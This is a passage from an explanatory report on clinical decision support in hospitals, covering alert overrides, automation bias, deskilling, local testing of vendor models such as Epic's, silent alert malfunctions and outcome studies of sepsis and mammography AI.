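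The quality of a filter trained on doctors' responses to alerts also depends on how the hospital records acceptance. When Park and colleagues used the log, 7% of overridden alerts and 7.7% of the others were relevant to the patient, so acceptance was almost useless for identifying which alerts were worth showing. Under their fuller definition of acceptance, 13 of the 21 alerts that doctors followed were relevant, compared with 15 of the 355 they overrode. Labels based on chart review might therefore have produced a useful filter, while the log's labels, though easier to collect, would mostly have reflected doctors' ordering habits.

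Personalized filters can hide a reminder for one patient and show it for another who also needs a vaccine, because the first patient's doctor ignores reminders. That doctor's patients may be the ones most likely to go unvaccinated. Chen and colleagues also note that they could not measure how doctors would have responded to the hidden alerts. A doctor who became more receptive would have few chances to show it. A hospital could reduce this problem by showing a small random share of the alerts the filter would otherwise hide.

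*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that filters which learn from users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. It instead proposes searching the record for evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely, and hiding the allergy alert if so. Liang (2025), in *SmartAlert*, describes a tool for hospital blood tests that also doesn't learn from users' responses. It predicts whether a repeat test would give a stable result and alerts the doctor when the test is unlikely to be useful. Both approaches predict something about the patient, so a doctor's habit of ignoring alerts can't cause them to hide more alerts.

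Acceptance also serves as a measure of success for finished tools. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts from MedGuard, a machine learning system that flags prescriptions that don't match a patient's diagnoses. This is far above the usual rate for drug alerts. But doctors could accept an alert by changing the prescription or by adding the missing diagnosis to the record, and adding a diagnosis may not change the patient's treatment.

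### Using language models to read the comments

Clinicians' comments on alerts are more informative than their clicks, but hospitals seldom have the staff to read them. Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in one year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could summarize the comments.

The study used eight alerts with 3,919 comments in all. Two physicians and GPT-4 each summarized the reasons clinicians gave, and five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which. GPT-4's summaries were more complete, averaging 3.4 against 2.7 for the physicians', and about equal in clarity and accuracy. The experts found no invented reasons. A score of 3.4 is only moderate, and the physicians presumably scored lower because reading hundreds of short comments is tedious. Newer models would probably do better.

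For the naloxone prescribing alert, the GPT-4 summary listed patients who already had the drug, patients who had declined it and patients under another doctor's care. A programmer could turn the first group into a rule that checks existing prescriptions. Summaries are therefore more useful for fixing alerts than an acceptance filter, which can only hide them.

The summaries give only the reasons clinicians wrote down, which can be unreliable. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians who said they would monitor a patient often did not. Liu and colleagues also excluded alerts with fewer than 20 comments, so an alert that staff dismiss without commenting would not get a summary. Their experts rated how useful the summaries would be but did not test whether anyone improved an alert with them.

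### Following advice that is wrong

Overrides leave a record, but when a clinician accepts bad advice, the log would count it as a success. Samal and colleagues found four patients whose doctors had apparently signed the alert's ready-made drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on the visit summary and wrote to say that they had never taken it.

Experiments can measure this error because researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions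 from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

The researchers then added explanations by highlighting areas of the chest X-ray. For the biased model, these areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. Clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

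Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

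Both experiments used image models that gave a short answer. Language models write fluent reasons for their advice, which could make errors easier to spot or easier to believe. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either accurate advice or advice with errors deliberately inserted in three of the cases.

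The physicians who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The 73.3% average includes the three cases with accurate advice. If the wrong advice didn't affect performance on those, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Training in AI didn't prevent the problem, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

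These results come from written cases, where clinicians can't examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague. The researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong, and half of the cases is far more than a clinician would expect from a current model. Clinicians who saw that many errors in practice would probably trust the tool less. Rare errors may be harder to catch, though, because clinicians have stopped looking for them. Agweyu and colleagues' 2026 trial in Kenya avoided the artificial setting, but it compared overall results for officers with and without the tool, which combine any harm from wrong advice with the benefit of good advice.

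### Skill after routine use of AI

Clinicians can catch a tool's mistakes only if they could do the task reasonably well without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that ability declines. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used it for some examinations and not for others.

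The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to trainees failing to learn.

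Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was not a randomized comparison of doctors who did and didn't use AI. The centers carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, when 734 patients were also examined with AI, and rushed doctors may miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. This suggests that something else also changed, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the markers they were used to did not appear, which would be easier to reverse but just as bad for the patient.

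### The clinician as the safeguard

Regulators and companies often point to the clinician as protection against a tool's mistakes, as in the FDA's criteria for decision support and Medicare's WISeR trial. Whether this protection works depends on how often the advice is wrong and how well clinicians tell good advice from bad.

Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, d the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, and f the share of right advice that they reject. If rejecting right advice always leads to a mistake, and rejecting wrong advice always avoids one, review by a clinician reduces the number of mistakes only when:

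w × d > (1 − w) × f

Suppose clinicians reject 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If 400 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, they catch 240 errors and introduce 60, which leaves 220 errors instead of 400. If only 50 are wrong, they catch 30 and introduce 95, which raises the total from 50 to 115. Clinicians whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the tool becomes more accurate.

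The Seoul alerts are an extreme example of a poor tool. Reviewers could judge 376 of them. Following all of these would have led to 348 wrong decisions, whereas the doctors made 23. The high override rates were a sign that the safeguard was working. When a tool is usually right, however, clinicians have to find a few errors among many sound recommendations, and the experiments suggest that people do this badly.

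Counting mistakes is not enough to justify letting an accurate tool act alone, because one missed allergy can do more harm than a hundred needless delays, and a clinician who rejects sound advice may choose a treatment that works equally well. But the calculation shows that adding a human reviewer isn't automatically safe. Pressing clinicians to accept more advice, or to question it more, will usually reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Hard stops have the same problem because they make both right and wrong alerts harder to reject.

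Clinicians would override right advice and follow wrong advice less often if they could better tell the two apart. They need information that helps them check the advice, such as the potassium result beside an alert about potassium, and enough time to look at it. The highlighted X-rays contained such information in principle, but busy clinicians could not make much use of it.

To find out how well its safeguard works, a hospital would have to estimate d and f for its own staff. Reviewers could read the charts for a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations, since reviewing only overrides would miss the wrong advice that staff followed. If clinicians use the tool every day, the hospital would also need to check their work on some cases without it, and repeat the check, because d may be lower in the third year than in the first.

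## What is tested before use and what fails afterwards

The more often a tool is wrong at a hospital, the more mistakes clinicians there have to catch. A vendor's figures from other hospitals are a poor guide to the local error rate, so someone has to test the tool on local patients. A test can examine four things, one of which is accuracy.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model predict its target variable here? | Its scores compared with the recorded labels of the hospital's own patients |
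| Is the target close enough to the intended goal? | The labels compared with chart reviews or a second measure, such as deaths |
| Do clinicians act on the output? | Orders and treatment with and without the tool |
| Do patients do better? | Outcomes with and without the tool, ideally from a randomized trial |

A tool can do well on one of these questions and badly on the next. The model used to select patients for extra care predicted their costs accurately, but cost was the wrong target. In Kenya, clinicians with AI Consult made better decisions, but their patients did not clearly benefit. Most of the testing that US hospitals report addresses the first question.

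### Which hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association asks US hospitals about predictive AI in a yearly technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analyzed the 2023 answers and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as summarized in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), adds the 2024 answers and separates thorough testing from occasional testing.

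| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023, at least a few models | 2023, all or most models | 2024, at least a few models | 2024, all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitored after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The Minnesota figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few. The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed between the two years, but the proportion of their models that they tested did.

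*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower shares from the same 2024 survey, probably because it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the health record. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% carried out all three checks on most of those models, and 32.6% carried out none.

All of these figures come from one person's answers for each hospital, typically the chief information officer's, and only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. Of those that did, 15% did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested for bias. The answers also don't show how good the tests were. A hospital that compared the care program's scores with later costs, separately for Black and White patients, could have reported testing for both accuracy and bias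 and still have missed the gap in health between the two groups.

Nong's team found that better-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to check them for accuracy and bias than hospitals that had bought theirs. In the federal report, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test. They were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37% of independent hospitals did in 2024, compared with 86% of those in a larger system). According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researchers suggested that hospitals might skip rigorous testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires it.

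This is probably the reverse of what is needed. A large teaching hospital is more likely to resemble the places where a vendor developed its model, so the vendor's figures are more likely to hold there. A rural hospital has more reason to doubt those figures but fewer people who could check them.

Many hospitals are adopting generative AI before they have settled how to test predictive AI. The shares that Everson and colleagues report imply that about 23% of hospitals using both kinds in 2024 did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to use generative AI already than those that did one or two. Of those that did all three, about 40% already used it and another 40% planned to start within a year, while 61% of hospitals that did only one check already used it. The difference may reflect caution, or it may arise because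 hospital chains tend to adopt software everywhere at once, and over half of for-profit hospitals planned to start within the same year.

A hospital that can't test a tool depends on what its vendor discloses. Tools that meet the FDA's four criteria for decision support don't go through its review, so the agency produces no figures for them. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a federal health IT rule that required developers of certified software to give users enough information to evaluate AI tools. President Trump then rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The association says this halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers, though rescinding an order does not by itself repeal a rule that an agency has already issued. Even with complete disclosure, a hospital would mostly learn how a model performed at sites the vendor chose.

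### Epic's tools away from the vendor's own sites

Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and publishes their AUROCs in documents for customers. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared those figures with results from every external validation they could find from January 2018 to August 2025. An external validation tests a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. The 22 studies covered more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

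| Epic tool | Studies | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |
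| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | – | 0.90 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 0.84 | – | None given |

Patel and colleagues report that Epic's confidence interval lay entirely above their own for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools. They conclude that Epic's figures overestimate how well its tools perform in practice.

That is fair for sepsis and missed appointments, but the table shows why an average can mislead. The readmission tool's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke hospitals, about what Epic had promised. Its worst result, 0.51, came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. The end-of-life tool reached 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, and 0.71 and 0.73 in two much smaller groups of cancer patients. Ranking is harder within a group like that because nearly everyone is seriously ill, which leaves few easy comparisons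 between sick and healthy people. The older adults made up 99% of the patients in those three studies, yet the average of 0.76 is closer to the results for cancer patients.

The averages come from a random-effects model, which assumes that each site has its own true AUROC and estimates their average. Patel and colleagues also calculated that, for every tool, at least 93% of the variation between results was due to real differences between studies rather than chance. A hospital choosing a tool therefore learns more from the range than from the average, and it can't know where in the range its own result will fall until it runs the tool on its own patients.

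Part of the gap for sepsis comes from different definitions of the condition, since Epic's first model predicted billing codes and the outside researchers mostly judged it by clinical criteria. Retraining the model on local patients would not have closed that part.

Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. The company said some newer versions let hospitals adapt a model to their own patients, and that it already advises customers to validate tools locally. The sepsis results from the second version support this. However, many organizations were still using the first version in 2025, so the older results were still relevant.

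The reply also means that a vendor's figure tells a hospital less about the model it will actually use. If each hospital should retrain the model, each ends up with a slightly different version that nobody else has tested. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for adapting the second sepsis model. A small hospital with 8,000 encounters a year would need more than four years of records, and its patients and practices may have changed in that time.

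A good AUROC on local patients would still not show that a tool will flag the patients at risk. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three large health systems and found a C-statistic of 0.815, which they called excellent. But the score had very low sensitivity and underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients will overdose, and a model gives those 10 a risk of 3% and everyone else a risk of 1%. Its AUROC is 1 because it ranks all 10 above everyone else, but a clinic that reviews only patients with a risk above 5% will miss all 10.

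Moving the threshold to 2% would solve the problem in this example, but a hospital has to find the right threshold on its own patients. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life tool flagged 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died, and 38% of its alerts were correct. Among older adults in general, the tool flagged 23% of those who died at the same threshold, and 22% of its alerts were correct.

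Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently before showing its output to anyone, and to budget for monitoring it afterwards. They also point out that their averages may be too favorable, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results and the review left out studies that did not report an AUROC.

### Alerts that break without anyone noticing

A tool that passes every test before launch can stop working later, even if it is a simple rule with no model. The best-known example in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) is an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid. The alert prompted doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

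In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still checked for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts still appeared. Patients who started it after the change had the new code and would never trigger the alert, but they weren't due for one until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault therefore had no effect for the first twelve months. After that, alerts gradually became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

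Suppose 1,000 patients have taken the drug for over a year, and a quarter of them stop and are replaced each year. Once the decline begins, the alert covers about 20 fewer patients each month, which no doctor would notice. One of the researchers found the fault by accident in February 2013, when he demonstrated the alert on test patients and it did not appear. The hospital's staff fixed it the next day.

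Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a line to the alert's daily counts from normal periods, allowing for gradual growth and lower counts on weekends. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, and the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

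The team then drew similar graphs for all 201 active alerts in the system and looked for odd patterns. They describe three more malfunctions.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New internal drug code | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
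| Reminders across the whole system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Blood-thinning drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | Fault in an outside drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The lead alert stopped because someone added two conditions to its rule, on the child's sex and on smoking, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule never applied to any child, even though Massachusetts law requires children to be tested regularly for lead. The matching alerts for other ages worked throughout. Hospital staff were supposed to log every edit, but nobody logged this one, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. They suspect that the editor meant to change a different rule. Years later someone removed the two conditions, again without logging the edit,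 and the alerts came back.

Users complained almost immediately about the extra alerts that appeared after the upgrade, such as recommendations for a mammogram and a Pap smear in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Users are less likely to notice a missing alert, because nothing appears on the screen. This is a serious weakness, because user reports are by far the most common way that hospitals discover malfunctions, according to the 29 chief medical information officers whom Wright and colleagues surveyed.

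All but two of those officers had seen at least one malfunction at their organization, and two thirds saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades to the record software, and eighteen blamed changes in codes or data fields. The survey shows that malfunctions are not limited to Boston, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because officers who had seen one were probably more likely to respond.

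Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues give a better estimate in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*. They examined 226 alerts in a commercial system over five years, covering 8,300 months of alert activity, and found 21 suspicious patterns. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would see about six such patterns a year. Some of the 21 patterns may not have been malfunctions, but the method also misses alerts that were faulty from the first day, because it relies on visible changes in alert counts.

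An alert can fail even when its code has not changed. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two failures that began in outside systems feeding data into the tool. One arose because staff did not know how a pharmacy system categorized its data. The other followed a laboratory's switch to a new instrument.

A made-up case shows how a better instrument can do this. An old machine reports a heart protein as 0.04 nanograms per milliliter, and its replacement reports the same concentration as 40 nanograms per liter. An alert that checks only the number, and warns of a heart attack above 0.1, will now flag healthy patients. The laboratory has no reason to think of the alert when it installs the machine, and the alert's owner may never hear about the machine.

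Other rules are wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which the software mishandled the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some, such as eye drops or skin creams, that deliver little of the drug to the bloodstream. An interaction warning built on such a list can appear for a harmless cream. A reminder to start a drug can also fail to appear because the software counts the patient's cream as treatment. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kinds of failure recurring across organizations and record systems, including faults that arose when staff moved alerts from one computing environment to another.

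Many of these faults start with routine technical work, such as an upgrade or a new code. In the 2024 survey, only 41% of hospitals named their IT staff among those accountable for evaluating predictive AI, the lowest share of any group, while two thirds named a special committee. A committee can approve a tool and review its accuracy once a year, but it's unlikely to hear that a drug's code has changed.

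### Broken logic, changed patients or changed practice

Hospitals that wait for complaints find only the obvious failures, so they need to keep measuring how their tools behave. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, a tool from factory quality control. The hospital plots a measure such as the number of daily alerts or a model's accuracy over time, marks the limits of its normal range, and investigates when a point falls outside them. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms, but the hospital takes longer to detect a real change.

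The amiodarone alert illustrates the trade-off. Suppose it normally appears 80 to 120 times a working day, then starts falling by about 2% a month. On a daily chart, a typical day's count would take ten or eleven months to drop below 80. A chart of monthly averages has much narrower limits because high and low days cancel out. If the days vary independently, its normal range would be about 95 to 105, and the decline would show within about three months. The lead alert would have stood out on either chart.

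A chart shows that something has changed without showing what. There are three broad possibilities, and each calls for a different response.

| | Broken logic | Changed patients | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is different | A code, rule, data feed or piece of software | Who comes to the hospital and how ill they are | How staff treat, test or document similar patients |
| Typical sign | A jump on the date of an upgrade or edit | A shift in ages, diagnoses or vital signs | A shift in orders or overrides, with similar patients |
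| How to check | Enter new test patients and see whether the alert appears | Compare patients before and after, and recalculate the tool's accuracy | Ask staff, and look for new policies or guidelines |
| Likely remedy | Repair the rule | Reset the threshold or retrain the model | Rewrite the alert or retire it |

Test patients are the most direct check for broken logic, because they stay the same while everything else changes. Wright and colleagues note that the Boston hospital had no routine for confirming that its other rules still worked after someone edited one. Such a routine would have caught the lead alert's failure, but it could have missed the amiodarone fault, because a test patient saved before November 2009 would have carried code 40 and kept triggering the alert for years. Testers need to enter new patients through the ordinary screens so that the records contain the system's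 current codes.

A change in the patient population can look like a malfunction even when the tool works as before. If the share of patients with the condition doubles from 30 in 1,000 to 60, the tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 130 alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 115. Of those 130, 36 are true and 94 are false, so the share of alerts that are correct rises from 16% to 28%. A manager who saw only the increase in alerts might raise the threshold just when more patients needed attention.

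Changed practice is the hardest of the three to see in the data, as the Mayo Clinic found with an alert about infection control. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinic searched for troublesome alerts between January and June 2023. Its record system logged about 51 million alert events in that time. Most were either hidden from staff or shown only as passive notices, but 3.7 million interrupted someone's work.

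The team started with the alerts that hospital staff had overridden most often. Eleven of the 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The team plotted each one's frequency over time and looked for points where it at least doubled or halved. They also sorted the overrides by hospital, department and type of user to see whether a problem was confined to one place. Then they showed the graphs to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, analysts and managers, and asked why each alert existed and why people dismissed it.

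Eight of the eleven alerts had been steady. The panel traced four of those to regulatory requirements, such as a nutrition check on admission, and the other four to poor design or timing. One alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and it appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Staff overrode it 99% of the time.

The other three alerts had risen sharply. One, which warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, surged in April 2023. Nobody on the panel knew much about it, so the team formed two smaller groups. The technical group checked the alert's triggers and found no errors or software changes. The other group, which included clinicians and managers from the site with the most overrides, found that the surge came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.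 The alert was also originally meant for infection control specialists, and someone had later set it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

The timing makes the masking policy a plausible but incomplete explanation. The policy ended across the whole organization, but a single location produced most of the overrides. A fault in shared software was also unlikely, since it would normally have affected every site. Al Wahsh and colleagues also blame the alert's design and the local culture.

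Whether this alert malfunctioned depends on the definition. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as a tool not working as its makers designed or expected. The isolation alert apparently did work as intended, so it wouldn't count. Al Wahsh and colleagues count any undesired output, such as an alert the hospital no longer needs. The broader definition is more useful to the nurse, who has to dismiss the message whatever its cause. But it can obscure who should act, because a programmer can't repair a rule that already works correctly, and a clinical manager has to decide whether anyone still needs it.

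The Mayo method ranks alerts by how often people override them, so it misses alerts that have stopped appearing. It would have detected the flood of reminders in Boston but not the missing lead tests. A hospital would also need to compare the expected and actual counts for every alert, including the rare ones.

Models need further checks because their inputs and labels both depend on what staff do. If the share of feverish patients who get a lactate test doubles while their temperatures and blood pressures stay the same, staff are ordering the test more often for patients who are probably no sicker than before. A sepsis model that uses the test as a sign of danger will then give these patients higher scores. Retraining may help, but if treatment has been preventing the outcomes the model predicts, a retrained model can learn to score treated patients as low risk even though they would have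 been at risk without treatment.

An alert can also fail because the patient's record is out of date, even if neither the software nor the practice has changed. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, drug allergy alerts appeared 101,492 times in 2023, and staff overrode 98.9% of them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, 70% concerned a drug that the patient had already received. In 52% of all the alerts, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The daily counts could have stayed level all year, and a test patient with a listed allergy would have triggered the alert correctly. To find the problem, the researchers had to check which drugs the patients had received.

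## What outcome studies of decision support found

Hospitals are least likely to test whether a tool helps patients, but researchers have studied this for some tools, with several encouraging results. Prescribing alerts have the longest research record. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of these alerts and found that prescribing improved in 58 (84%). Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care.

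These figures count studies and don't measure the average effect. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results, so a tiny improvement counts the same as a large one. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). Most of those 56 compared the periods before and after an alert's launch, and only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. Researchers are also more likely to publish a success than a failure.

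The type of alert seems to matter. Alerts that drew on a patient's laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, while drug interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10. A likely reason is that alerts based on a patient's own results are more often relevant. But in a randomized trial in Dutch intensive care units, interaction alerts tailored to those units reduced dangerous drug combinations and shortened patients' stays.

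Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing seems to lead to better outcomes, but they warn against assuming so. The warning has more support, because 84% of the studies did not report outcomes. In one study that did, surgical infections increased when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner after heart surgery, although the rate stayed within limits the researchers considered acceptable.

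### Two sepsis systems linked to fewer deaths

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, came from Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it replaced a simple rule in one hospital's Epic software that raised an alert for any patient with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. A clinician reviews each TREWS alert and confirms it if sepsis seems likely.

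Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, which excluded patients doctors were already treating. The death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

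All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation, not hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm and may have confirmed the clearest cases first. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones, but the speed of confirmation doesn't affect survival.

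| | Obvious symptoms | Vague symptoms | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Quick confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 4.2 percentage points, although it prevented no deaths. Adjusting for vague symptoms removes this error only if the records show which patients had them, and they may not. If clinicians instead responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death, the study would understate the benefit of quick confirmation.

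*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined the launch of COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, in the university's two emergency departments in December 2022. The model predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, and labels a case "indeterminate" if the data look too unfamiliar to judge. When a nurse opens a flagged patient's chart, an alert lists the main factors behind the prediction and prompts the nurse to respond. For more than half of the alerts, nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month.

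The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, against an expected 11.4%, which amounts to 22 fewer deaths than expected.

However, the actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%. The 11.4% figure is a statistical forecast of the death rate without the tool, based on earlier trends, the season and the patients' condition. Some adjustment is reasonable, because most of the five months fell in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the forecast relied on less than two years of data, collected during the COVID-19 pandemic. Compared with the actual earlier rate, the improvement is 0.8 points, or about nine lives.

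The study's other figures also give some reason for caution. Before the launch, the two departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis per day, and afterward they recorded about 7.9. Deaths stayed at about three every four days, so the death rate fell because the number of recorded cases grew. The alerts could have led doctors to test and treat milder cases, which then met the definition of sepsis. Alternatively, winter could have brought more patients and the tool could have saved some of them. Patients were about equally ill in both periods when their sepsis began, which favors the second explanation.

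The model issued about 1,100 alerts in the five months. If a fifth were correct, as in earlier tests, they identified roughly 220 patients with sepsis. Saving 22 of these patients would mean preventing nearly all the deaths expected in an average group of that size. The flagged patients may have been sicker than average, or the alerts may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in all patients, as Boussina and colleagues suggest. But a smaller benefit is easier to believe, and the confidence interval extends down to 0.3 percentage points, or three or four lives.

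### The Swedish mammography trial

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast screening trial that assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer.

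Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% with the standard method. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates, so healthy women were no more likely to have a false alarm. Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).

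The remaining cancers are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse on this measure, and it did.

These rates imply that screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been visible at the next screening, and others might have grown too slowly to cause harm. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, which is more encouraging because screening most needs to prevent these. It will take much longer to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

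### Fewer errors, but similar recoveries

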